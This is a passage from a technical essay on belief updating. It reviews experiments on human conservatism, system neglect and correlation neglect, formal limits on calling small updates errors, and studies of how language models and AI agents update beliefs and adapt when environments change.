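| Log-likelihood ratio of a ball, 60/40 urns | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 75/25 urns | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 90/10 urns | 2.20 | 1.71 |

As with the stars, people adjusted too little to the environment. The true chance of a switch varied by a factor of ten, but people responded as if it varied by a factor of three. They gave noisy balls too much weight and precise balls too little. Chinnis and Peterson similarly wrote in 1968 that their subjects noticed differences in the value of evidence but "were not adequately sensitive" to them. Participants who only half believed the figures on the screen would respond the same way, so the pattern does not prove that people were careless.

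The raw answers from this experiment are less clear than the fitted values. In the most changeable setting with the most precise signals, a blue ball typically raised people's probability by 0.116 when it should have raised it by 0.231. In the most stable and noisy setting, the figures were 0.022 and 0.056. Massey and Wu measured the shortfall in probability points, and by that measure it is larger in the first setting. But people made 50 percent of the correct change in the first setting and 39 percent in the second, which is the reverse of what system neglect predicts.

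The second experiment is more convincing. Massey and Wu chose sequences that gave nearly the same correct answer in very different settings. For example, three reds followed by three blues give a 41 percent probability of a switch with 60/40 urns and a 5 percent chance of switching. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red gives the same probability with 80/20 urns and a 15 percent chance of switching. The 32 participants should therefore have given similar answers, but they tended to overestimate the probability in the stable, noisy settings, where the balls suggested a change, and underestimate it in the changeable, precise ones. For 29 of the 32, most comparisons between settings went in the predicted direction. Random error that pulls extreme answers toward the middle cannot explain this, because the correct answers were all between about 40 and 60 percent.

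In a third experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball instead of giving a probability. A person should start predicting blue once the probability of a blue urn passes 50 percent. In the most stable and noisy setting, people first predicted blue when that probability was only 11 percent on average, but in the most changeable and precise setting they waited until it was 90 percent. Overall, they changed their predictions 42 percent more often than a Bayesian would, whereas the people who stated probabilities in the first experiment had mostly adjusted them too little. Whether people seem to update too little can therefore depend on the task.

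The pattern has appeared in other tasks. *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) found that forecasters overreacted to their errors in stable conditions and underreacted in unstable ones, and that these mistakes did more harm in stable conditions. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) found a similar pattern among buyers and sellers setting prices before a possible change.

### Does practice help?

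Massey and Wu's participants met a new setting on almost every trial, so they had little chance to get used to any of them. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students 20 trials each in a single setting and told them after every trial whether and when the urn had switched. When the researchers compared pairs of settings, underreaction was greater in the one with more precise signals or more frequent change in 43 of 48 comparisons, and in 40 of 48 during the last four trials alone.

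Practice helped mainly with 90/10 urns. *Learning to Detect Change* (2013), a draft of the study, estimates that people's sensitivity to these precise signals rose during the experiment but was still too low at the end.

To understand why people learned so little, Li and colleagues considered a simple habit of raising the probability by a fixed amount after each blue ball and adjusting it by another fixed amount after each red one. With well-chosen amounts, this habit comes close to the Bayesian answer in any one setting. But the best increase after a blue ball is 0.05 in the most stable and noisy setting and 0.58 in the most changeable and precise one. Someone who used 0.25 in every setting would show system neglect.

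Feedback does not always help people find the right step. With 90/10 urns and a 2 percent chance of a switch, the steps that would have earned the most on one example trial earned an average of 76 cents out of a possible 80 on the other trials. With 75/25 urns and a 10 percent chance of a switch, the best steps for one example trial averaged 22 cents on the others, so a person who learned from that trial would often have been misled.

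### Reports that share an origin

There is less evidence that people adjust when reports share a source. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked people to estimate an unknown number from the noisy estimates of four computers. In one condition, participants saw four independent estimates. In the other, they saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged that estimate with one from another computer. Participants knew how the reports were calculated and could recover the original estimates with simple arithmetic.

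Suppose the four computers estimate 20, 8, 12 and 16. The best guess from these figures alone is their average, 14. In the second condition, a participant would see 20, 14, 16 and 18, which average 17. A participant who averages these numbers gives the first computer's estimate 62.5 percent of the weight, when it should get 25 percent.

Many participants made this mistake, known as correlation neglect, while others largely avoided it. Most had the arithmetic skills to do better, and their answers improved considerably when the experimenters drew their attention to the independent estimates behind the reports.

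Many people in this experiment let one estimate influence them several times, even though the experimenters had explained the repetition. This is the opposite error to conservatism. People who habitually discount repeated evidence should have discounted it here, so the result weakens the suggestion that bookbag subjects updated too little because they suspected that the evidence overlapped. The suggestion could still be right, because people might discount obvious repetition, such as one red chip after another, but miss an overlap hidden inside averages.

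Correlation neglect is easier to reconcile with Navon's view that a general tendency to revise too little could compensate for unnoticed overlap between reports. But such a tendency would not show that people had recognised any dependence between them.

Lopes blamed averaging for much of the conservatism in bookbag tasks, where people update too little on chips drawn from a bag. The same habit could also make people too easily swayed by repeated reports. Averaging is the right way to combine independent, equally accurate estimates of a number, but when reports overlap, it counts the shared part more than once. People could therefore make both errors without holding any belief about whether the evidence is independent.

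### Differences between people

The evidence suggests that most people allow for change but adjust that allowance too little, and that many don't account for reports' shared origins even when they know about them. Neither description fits everyone. In the 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, a Bayesian would have earned $12.95 on average, and a person who always answered 50 percent would have earned $8.00. Participants averaged $11.05, but individual earnings ranged from $2.03 to $15.19. Luck and the different settings explain some of that range but can hardly explain a result as low as $2.03.

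*Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis* tested a larger community sample on a task in which the source of the evidence changed. Everyone was less accurate than an ideal observer, but about 77 percent did better than a rule that adds up all the evidence as if the source never changed, and 88 percent did better than a rule that uses only the latest observation.

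Some of these differences may come from what people expect. Nassar and colleagues found that people differed considerably in how much a surprising number affected them, and could explain this by assuming that people expected changes at different rates.

Other people may misjudge why outcomes vary. Piray cites experiments published in 2024 and 2026 in which people changed their learning rates in the wrong direction. This can happen when someone mistakes noise for change, and so updates more as observations become noisier. The same person also updates more when the world actually changes faster, which is correct, so an experiment that varied only the rate of change, like that of Behrens and colleagues, would not reveal the mistake.

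## Can behaviour alone show whether a small update is an error?

Most of the evidence on human updating consists of people's answers, from which researchers inferred what those people must have been assuming. A single draw from a 70/30 bag is enough to show that this kind of inference has a limit.

### One answer, two explanations

Suppose a listener starts at 50 percent, hears the assistant call "red" and answers 58.4 percent. The benchmark shift is 0.85 in log-odds and the listener has moved 0.34, an accuracy ratio of 0.40. Perhaps the listener takes in only 40 percent of what each chip is worth, which would be an error. But perhaps the listener thinks the assistant names the right colour only 71 percent of the time. By the formula for a single report, the probability of hearing "red" from the mostly red bag is then

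0.3 + 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.584

and from the mostly blue bag it is 0.416. For this listener, 58.4 percent is exactly right.

More draws from the same bags don't help. Both kinds of listener add 0.34 for every "red" and subtract 0.34 for every "blue", so they agree after any sequence of calls. They part only when the bags change:

| Bags | Answer after one "red", taking in 40 percent | Answer after one "red", assuming 71 percent reliability | Reliability that would justify the 40 percent answer |
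|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 70/30 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 90/10 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 99/1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

With 90/10 bags the gap is small, 0.71 against 0.67, but an evaluator with enough data could detect it. That might not settle the matter, because somebody defending the listener could say that the listener trusts the assistant 76 percent of the time with these bags (last column), perhaps because mistakes are rarer when nearly all the chips look alike. If the assumed reliability can differ for every pair of bags, taking in 40 percent is always correct.

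### How far the excuse stretches

Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed that this problem is general. Any laboratory test of updating also tests how the subjects understand the experiment. Shmaya and Yariv conclude that if the analyst doesn't restrict what that understanding could be, "anything goes", meaning that correct updating can account for any behaviour, including beliefs that seem too slow to change.

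With two hypotheses, their result requires the starting belief to lie strictly between the lowest and highest beliefs that the evidence could lead to, unless the evidence never moves it. Some very odd behaviour meets this condition. For example, a listener might start out 50 percent confident that the bag is mostly red, go to 51 percent on hearing "red" and drop to 10 percent on hearing "blue". That is correct for someone who thinks the assistant says "red" 99.5 percent of the time with the mostly red bag and 95.6 percent with the mostly blue one. A listener who moves the wrong way after both colours also meets the condition, since they may think the assistant has the colours reversed.

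A listener who starts at 50 percent and goes to 60 percent after "red" or 55 percent after "blue" does not satisfy it. If both possible calls would leave you above 50 percent, you should have been above 50 percent already. But Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, found that this restriction depends on the assumption that the reasoner expects only the kinds of evidence that can really occur. Without it, the listener might have thought there was a 20 percent chance of a third message, which never came but would have lowered their belief to 20 percent. If they thought "red" and "blue" equally likely, at 40 percent each, the three possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 50 percent.

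Molavi proves that if there are finitely many hypotheses and the reasoner starts by giving each a nonzero probability, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' theorem. This holds even when the analyst can measure beliefs perfectly and observe a large population of identical reasoners.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, leads to a similar conclusion. A complete rule for responding to evidence is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. If there are finitely many states and some technical conditions hold, every admissible rule is one that a Bayesian with some prior would follow. The theorem treats the probability of each piece of evidence in each state as fixed and lets only the prior vary, so whether it can justify a given behaviour depends heavily on which states the analyst includes.

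The listener who answers 58.4 percent shows how much. Each answer's score is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the bag is mostly red and 0 if it is mostly blue, so lower scores are better. The first row of the table covers a world in which the assistant is always right, and the second row covers one in which it is right 71 percent of the time. The scores are the same for both bags.

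| Assistant | Average score for answering 0.70 or 0.30 | Average score for answering 0.584 or 0.416 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.210 | 0.223 |
| Right 71 percent of the time | 0.256 | 0.243 |

If the analyst allows only the states in the first row, the smaller update is worse whichever bag is in use, and no prior over the bags can justify it. Adding the states in the second row makes the smaller update admissible, even though the listener's behaviour is the same in both analyses.

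### When "it may be hedging" is a real hypothesis

An evaluator who sees only small updates cannot rule out that the reasoner is hedging, but this doesn't make hedging likely, because an explanation that could fit any answer gains no support from fitting this one. Small updates alone don't prove an error either. To test the claim that the reasoner is hedging, someone has to specify which environments it might be assuming.

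*Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (Deb and Renou, 2021) studies what an observer can conclude from several people's choices over time. In one version of the model, each person has private evidence, but in every period all of it favours the same side. Some patterns of choice are then impossible for Bayesians if the state of the world is fixed, but every pattern is possible if the analyst can assume any changes in the state.

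Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, argue that there should be limits on how violations can be explained away, and work out what distrust would imply if the reasoner applied it consistently. Their reasoner thinks that a source works as described with some probability, called trust, and otherwise follows one particular alternative process. The 71 percent listener is an example, because being right 71 percent of the time is the same as naming the true colour 42 percent of the time and tossing a coin the rest of the time.

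A reasoner like this responds to how rare a message is as well as to its likelihood ratio. Noor and Yang compare a text asking for money from a family member with one from an acquaintance. In their example, the relative asks with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not, and the acquaintance asks with probability 0.0002 if in need and 0.0001 if not, so both requests have a likelihood ratio of 2. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the text comes from a scammer who always asks, the relative's request still multiplies the odds of need by 1.97, but the acquaintance's multiplies them by only 1.01. Someone who counted only 40 percent of every log-likelihood ratio would multiply the odds by 1.32 in both cases.

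Because of that difference, behaviour can be evidence against distrust, but only if the degree of trust and the suspected alternative stay the same across sources. Noor and Yang acknowledge that they will not always do so. For instance, a sender's credibility may depend on what the sender claims about the evidence.

A reasoner's predictions can also narrow the possible explanations for a small update. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) shows that an updating rule, combined with the reasoner's forecast of its own future beliefs, is enough to identify the model of the evidence it is using, if such a model exists. Suppose the listener is already 90 percent sure of the mostly red bag. A listener who thinks the assistant is right 71 percent of the time should give the next call a 57 percent chance of being "red", while one who trusts the assistant completely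 but updates too little should give it a 66 percent chance. The second listener's forecasts are also inconsistent. Averaged over the two possible calls, they imply that the listener's belief will rise from 90 to 90.6 percent, and someone who expects that rise should already have raised their belief.

### Three standards for a hedge

Even when an evaluator knows what a reasoner assumes, "is this update an error?" can mean different things.

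Asking whether a small update is an error can mean asking whether it is coherent with the reasoner's own assumptions. A listener who says that the assistant is always right and still answers 58.4 percent fails this standard. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by comparing each shift in a model's log-odds with the likelihood ratio the same model assigns to the evidence. Coherence is a weak standard, because a reasoner with absurd assumptions can meet it perfectly.

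A stricter standard is that the assumptions must also respond to information about the environment. Suppose the listener checks a hundred of the assistant's calls against the chips and finds all of them correct. An assistant who was right 71 percent of the time would almost never get all hundred right, so a listener who still assumes 71 percent is ignoring relevant evidence, even if each update is coherent.

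Finally, the hedge is correct only if its assumptions fit the environment. If the assistant is right 71 percent of the time, the mostly red bag is in use on 58.4 percent of the occasions when the listener hears "red". If the assistant is always right, the figure is 70 percent, and the listener's answer is too low whatever the reasons behind it. A reasoner's assumptions can also fit by luck. Someone who assumes every source is 71 percent reliable will be right only about the sources that happen to be, so a system that has to work in many environments also needs responsiveness.

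An update can be wrong even if the reasoner had good grounds for it. Suppose the assistant was right on 71 percent of thousands of past calls, but began wearing glasses this morning and now makes no mistakes. A listener who knows the record but doesn't know about the glasses has done nothing wrong in answering 58.4 percent, but anyone who bets on that answer will get worse odds than they could have had. The answer and the reasoner should be judged separately because the remedies differ. This listener needs to hear about the glasses, while a listener who updates incoherently needs to reason differently. The listener is excused only if they would change their answer on hearing about the glasses.

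Fit also depends on which cases the evaluator counts. If the evaluator picks an assistant at random from a pool with an average reliability of 71 percent, and the listener can't tell the assistants apart, then 58.4 percent is the right answer to a single call even when the chosen assistant is perfectly reliable.

### Tests that need no model of the evidence

An evaluator can test a reasoner's beliefs without knowing how the evidence arose, provided the questions are eventually settled. One test is to check for predictable drift. A reasoner who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so its beliefs about a fixed question should not, on average, move in a direction that anyone could have predicted from those beliefs.

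Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this into a test of how much beliefs move. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty by

π(1 − π)

where π is the current probability. Uncertainty is greatest, at 0.25, when π is 0.5, and falls to zero when the reasoner knows the answer. For a Bayesian whose assumptions fit the environment, expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives. Someone who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer should therefore have an average total movement of 0.25.

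The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief goes from π to π′, its movement minus its reduction in uncertainty is

(2π − 1)(π − π′)

Without predictable drift, π′ equals π on average, so the average of the whole expression is zero.

Take the listener who starts at 0.5, hears "red", answers 0.584 and then learns which bag it was. The first change is 0.084, and its square is 0.007. The second change is 0.416 if the bag is mostly red and 0.584 if it is mostly blue, so the expected total depends on how often each happens:

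| Assistant | Chance of the mostly red bag after "red" | Expected movement on learning the answer | Expected total | Required total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.70 | 0.223 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Right 71 percent of the time | 0.584 | 0.243 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

By symmetry, the figures are the same after "blue". The test marks an answer as under-updating when the reports are reliable and passes the same answer when they are not. The evaluator needs only the listener's probabilities and the right answers, and does not have to decide how reliable the assistant was.

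The movement test also detects drifts that cancel out when all the changes in belief are averaged. With a perfect assistant, the listener's belief after "red" drifts upward on average, from 0.584 to 0.70, and after "blue" it drifts downward by the same amount, so the overall average is zero. Augenblick and Rabin's formula counts drift away from 0.5 in either direction as missing movement.

Failing the test does not show what caused the misfit. A listener who wrongly thinks the perfect assistant is right 71 percent of the time has the same expected movement, 0.23, as one who correctly thinks the assistant is perfect but misjudges the chips. A reasoner who gives too much weight to existing beliefs can also move too little, even if it weighs new evidence correctly.

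For one broad class of updating rules, an evaluator only needs to check whether beliefs drift predictably. Cripps, in *Divisible Updating*, considers rules that give the same result whether the evidence arrives all at once or in pieces, and proves that any such rule without predictable drift must be Bayesian. Updating by 40 percent of every log-likelihood ratio is one of these rules, so if a system that follows it has beliefs that don't drift predictably, it must be discounting the evidence correctly.

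Augenblick and Rabin applied the movement test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They found about 20 percent more movement than reduction in uncertainty. Conservatism alone would produce the opposite. An algorithm that estimated each team's chances during baseball games showed slightly less movement than reduction in uncertainty.

### What these tests can miss

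The shortfall in the listener's movement averages only 0.02, and each question is noisy. An evaluator would need roughly 130 independent questions with known answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level. Under-updating is easier to see when each question comes with more evidence. Augenblick and Rabin simulated reasoners who saw 20 signals, each as informative as a chip from a 75/25 bag, before learning the answer. Those with an accuracy ratio of 0.75 had 73 percent of the required movement, and those with a ratio of 0.85 had 84 percent.

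We can never tell from someone's changing beliefs about a single question that they updated too little. Suppose a politician has a 50 percent chance of getting through a long campaign without a gaffe, and will lose the election after making one. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises the chance of victory. Half the time the candidate wins, and a rational observer's belief has risen from 50 to 100 percent in steps so small that the sum of their squares is close to zero. Too much movement is easier to establish. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian starting at 0.5 has less than a 5 percent chance of this sum exceeding 2.69.

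A reasoner who ignores the evidence completely also passes the test. A listener who stays at 0.5 until the answer arrives makes one change of 0.5, and its square is exactly 0.25. With a reliable report of one 70/30 chip, the shortfall is greatest for a listener whose estimate is 0.60 and disappears as the estimate approaches 0.50. A system that learns nothing therefore does better on this test than one that updates too little, so the evaluator has to check separately that the system's beliefs respond to evidence at all.

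Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A listener who starts at 0.5 might answer 0.584 after a chip from a 70/30 bag and 0.627 after one from a 55/45 bag, where the right answers are 0.70 and 0.55. In an equal mixture of the two tasks, the listener's average movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in belief until the truth is revealed, is 0.25. Correct answers would give the same average, so the listener passes a test of average movement despite being wrong on both tasks.

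Random noise in the reported probabilities adds movement, which can hide under-updating. If the listener's middle answer varied randomly around 0.584 with a standard deviation of about 0.10, the added movement would cancel the whole shortfall. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) correct for this noise in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* because it can make even a perfectly rational system seem to overreact.

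For either test, the evaluator has to ask about a particular moment, such as which bag was in use at the fifth draw. If the assistant may swap the bags, confidence about the bag now in use should fall between draws, and either test would wrongly count that fall as an error.

Finally, a pass applies only to the environment the questions came from. Suppose an evaluator collects several hundred answers from a system whose source is right 71 percent of the time, and finds an average movement of 0.25. The system's hedged answer of 58.4 percent fits that source. If it gives the same answer when the source is perfect, its average movement will be 0.23, but the evaluator will find this out only by asking questions that use the perfect source.

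## Do language models under-update, and do they adjust to change?

Anyone who says that a language model updates too little has to say how large the update should have been. Imran and colleagues took that figure from the models' own likelihoods.

### Checking a model against its own likelihoods

In one of their cases, a speaker who has been discussing literature says that they prefer reading social observers, then begins to name a favourite author. The researchers recorded the probabilities that a model gave to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" at that point, with and without the remark about social observers. The observed update is the change in the log-odds between the two names. They then put the author's name first and recorded the probability that the model gave to the remark after each name. The expected update is the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities.

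Suppose a model assigns a remark four times the probability after "Jane Austen" as after "William Shakespeare". Reading the remark first should then multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by four. Imran and colleagues collected 6,460 such cases across ten subjects and fitted a line relating the observed updates to the expected ones. The slope, which works like an average accuracy ratio, ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. At a slope of 0.48, the remark would only about double the odds.

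This method avoids several problems that an outside benchmark has. The researchers measure the prior, so a hidden one cannot distort the result. Doubt about the speaker cannot explain under-updating either, because the expected update depends on how likely the speaker is to make the remark, which already allows for careless or insincere speakers.

The method assumes that sentence order makes no difference. But these models predict text, and people who name an author before describing their taste may express themselves differently from people who do the reverse, so a perfect predictor of text could have a slope other than 1. Imran and colleagues also found lower slopes when a model assigned a low probability to the wording of the evidence, and they could not explain why every model seemed to under-update.

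Random error may be part of the reason, because errors in the expected updates flatten the fitted line. If such errors caused all the scatter around the line, the true slope would be the fitted slope divided by the square of the correlation. The last column of the table gives this upper limit for the largest model listed in each family:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Fitted slope | Upper limit on the true slope |
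|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five limits are below 1, so errors of this kind could explain much of the shortfall but not all of it. The correlation between observed and expected updates was higher in larger models. But none of the models had more than 15 billion parameters, and all were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. Imran and colleagues warn against extending the result to other kinds of model.

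### Coins, games and laboratory data

Samanta and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads was 25, 50 or 75 percent. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100.

A strong prior that coins are fair, like the earlier one worth 100 flips, could explain the small models' estimates. But such a prior can only pull an estimate towards 50 percent, so the larger models' overshooting needs another explanation.

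The wording of the question may provide an explanation, because the models had to predict the next flip. If a coin has a 75 percent chance of heads, someone who always predicts heads will be right 75 percent of the time, but someone who predicts heads 75 percent of the time will be right only 62.5 percent of the time. A model that has learned to give the best single answer should therefore put nearly all its probability on heads, even if it has estimated the coin's bias perfectly. The small models' estimates also sometimes changed visibly when the same flips arrived in one prompt instead of one at a time.

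In repeated games, updates can start at the right size and then shrink. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three models with between 20 and 70 billion parameters play repeated games against an opponent of one of two types. Each type chose between two actions with its own fixed probabilities. The researchers asked each model which type it faced, and also trained a probe, a simple statistical readout, to recover the opponent's type from the model's internal activity. For Llama 3.1 70B, the beliefs that the probe recovered moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later.

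This might be a sensible allowance for change. The basic prompt for these games stated that players "may adapt their strategies", although the opponent's strategy never changed. Suppose one type of opponent chooses action A 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and a player allows for a possible switch between them. Over many games, the slope of this player's updates against the fixed-opponent benchmark starts at 1 and settles at 0.84 once the player's confidence levels off. If the types choose A 90 and 10 percent of the time, it settles at 0.36. An evaluator should therefore expect a falling slope from a player who believed the prompt.

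Other results make this explanation less likely. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar decline in a poker game and in The Chameleon, a party game in which one player, the chameleon, hides that they don't know a word the others know. An opponent's card does not change during a hand of poker, and the same player remains the chameleon throughout a round. The updates also became less closely related to the evidence. In the games against two types of opponent, the correlation between observed and correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value by round 10.

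In round 15, the probe could most easily recover the opponent's first and most recent actions from Llama's internal activity, and had the most trouble with those in the middle. A player who discounted old evidence because the opponent might have changed would have given the first action the least weight, so this is another hint that Llama was not doing so. However, information that a probe can recover does not necessarily influence the model's beliefs.

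Akke and colleagues found the opposite error in newer models. They had five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, search seven sets of laboratory results for the best protein, catalyst or chemical reaction. The models proposed experiments in batches and received outcomes from existing records, so the right answer never changed. A separate language model read their reasoning and estimated how likely the models thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate.

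The movement test and a test for predictable drift both indicated overreaction at every step, whether the prompt gave the full chemical names, replaced them with generic labels or removed the chemistry altogether. Beliefs derived from the models' choice of experiments gave much the same result as beliefs derived from their reasoning.

Beliefs moved furthest after the first batch of data, and another possible cause is that the models started out overconfident. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of claims that are true only 60 percent of the time. When it learns the answers, its average movement will be 0.33, but its uncertainty will fall by only 0.09. Its initial overconfidence makes it fail the movement test even if it responds perfectly to the data. Such overconfidence could explain much of the first jump, and perhaps the later excess too if the models became overconfident again after each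 batch.

Akke and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by He and colleagues, in which models that reasoned repeatedly about a question drifted back towards their initial beliefs. They also cite card-drawing experiments in which models overreacted to weak signals. Language models therefore don't all err in the same direction. Doubling the updates of Imran's base models would bring them closer to coherence, but the same correction would make the models in the laboratory study worse.

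### Forgetting after a shift

In all these tests, what the model had to work out stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues changed it halfway through. They showed models with 2 to 8 billion parameters 100 observations in one of two tasks. In the first, a loaded die favoured one face for 50 rolls and a different one for the next 50. In the second, the first 50 numbers were scattered around 2 and the next 50 around −2.

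Before each observation, the researchers recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible outcomes. They compared these with the predictions of a Bayesian reasoner who discounts old evidence by a fixed factor, and found the factor that gave the closest match over the whole sequence. The best-fitting factor was below 1 for every model.

To see why, take the second task and ignore the random scatter. A reasoner with perfect memory averages all the numbers so far, while one with a discount factor of 0.9 relies mainly on the last ten or so:

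| Observations since the shift | Estimate with perfect memory | Estimate with a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.33 | −0.61 |
| 50 | 0.00 | −1.98 |

With perfect memory, the estimate is still halfway between the old and new averages at the end of the experiment. Almost any model that gives recent numbers extra weight will therefore fit a factor below 1 better than perfect memory. This is evidence of forgetting but not of adaptation, because a model that always favours the latest part of its prompt would also fit a factor below 1 if the numbers had never shifted, and in that case forgetting would make its estimates worse. Zhang and colleagues did not include a sequence without a shift, so their results cannot show whether the models forgot more because the numbers had shifted.

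Fitting a single factor to the whole sequence also hides when the forgetting happens. A reasoner watching for abrupt changes would keep all the earlier evidence during the first 50 observations. It would then drop nearly all of it within two or three observations of the shift, because a jump from 2 to −2 is four times the typical scatter. The fitted factor would make this look like moderate forgetting throughout.

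Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are proficient at discounted updating, partly because the gap between a model and its best-fitting discounter was usually less than 13 percent of the total error. But the rest of the total is the discounter's own error in predicting the data, including its slow recovery after the shift. When that error is large, a gap below 13 percent of the total isn't necessarily small. Zhang and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models forgot faster than base models that saw the same kind of data, so the rate of forgetting depends partly on training. Whether it also depends on the environment remains open.

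### When order should not matter

Forgetting is a mistake if the question is about something that cannot change, such as whether a defendant committed a crime. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) divided historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into pieces of evidence. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, received the evidence in three rounds and chose after each round whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first in one condition and last in the other.

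First-round verdicts should differ between the two conditions, because the models have seen different evidence. When the researchers told GPT-5 to update as a Bayesian, it convicted in 87 percent of cases after seeing the strongest prosecution evidence and in 22 percent after seeing the weakest. After the third round, the models have seen the same evidence in both conditions, so its order should no longer matter.

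A model that treated guilt as if it might have changed during the trial would give the last round too much weight, so it would convict more often when the prosecution's best evidence came last. Cheng and colleagues report that models instead convicted more often when that evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' theorem. They describe this as a primacy bias. If they are right, allowing for change could not have produced the models' error.

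Some of their evidence does not support that reading. They point out that conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, but a Bayesian's conviction rate would also fall if the later evidence favoured the defendant. Only a difference in final verdicts between orders shows that order had an effect it should not have had.

### Sticking with one choice

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested whether models keep checking an option they have rejected. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 did a bandit task, choosing 100 times between two planets that sometimes had gold. In one version, both planets had gold 25 percent of the time. In the second, one planet had gold 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent.

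When the planets were equally good, the models tended to start with the one named first and then settle on one planet for most of the run. When one planet was better, they usually found it and stayed. With the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 1 or 2 percent of disappointing visits, and GPT-4.1 after 10 percent.

Wang and colleagues call this rigidity, but the models lost very few rewards because of it here. Gemini earned 74.2 rewards on average with those settings, and a player who knew the better planet from the start would expect 75. If both planets give rewards at the same rate, a player loses nothing by staying with one. The reward rates never changed, so the models had little reason to keep checking.

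The researchers also fitted a learning model to the choices and concluded that the language models learned slowly. When one planet was better, each new outcome closed between 17 and 33 percent of the gap between expectation and result. That is fast for a fixed world, where someone who started from a uniform prior should, after 20 visits to a planet, close less than 5 percent of the gap with each new outcome. The rigidity came mainly from the second part of the fitted model, which describes how consistently a player chooses the planet that currently looks better.

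This makes it hard to predict what would happen if the better planet stopped yielding gold. The researchers capped the consistency parameter at 5, and nearly all the fitted values were at the cap. Suppose a model's estimate has dropped to 0.25 for its favourite planet and is still zero for the other, where it has never found gold. With a consistency of 5, it would try the other planet 22 percent of the time and soon discover the change, but if its true consistency were 20, it would try that planet less than 1 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues leave bandits with changing rewards to future work.

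### Agents in altered environments

Current models often work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, where a wrong assumption can make a sensible plan fail. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took successful attempts at such tasks and changed something that each attempt had relied on. For example, they might make read-only a folder where the agent would normally save its work. The goal stayed the same and the task remained solvable, but the instructions did not mention the change.

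Seven models tried both versions of 140 tasks, five times each:

| Model | Original tasks solved (percent) | Altered tasks solved (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 |

Success also fell on two other sets of tasks, by averages of 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points. The researchers kept only changes that defeated a known solution, so these drops do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but much worse on the altered ones, so skill at a task does not guarantee that a model will succeed when its assumptions fail.

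Singh and colleagues then used the instructions to tell the agents what had changed, but not how to deal with it. This recovered 71.7 percent of the lost performance on average, so most of the loss came from failing to work out what had changed. The rest came from the altered tasks being harder even for an agent that knew about the change.

The agents had usually seen the evidence. According to another model that labelled each step, GPT-5.5 recognised that something was different in 80.6 percent of its attempts, and Grok-4.20 in 80.0 percent. But GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5 percent of attempts, compared with 47.1 percent for Grok. The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 percent of the altered tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9 percent at its highest. Kimi-2.6, however,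 did best at a medium setting.

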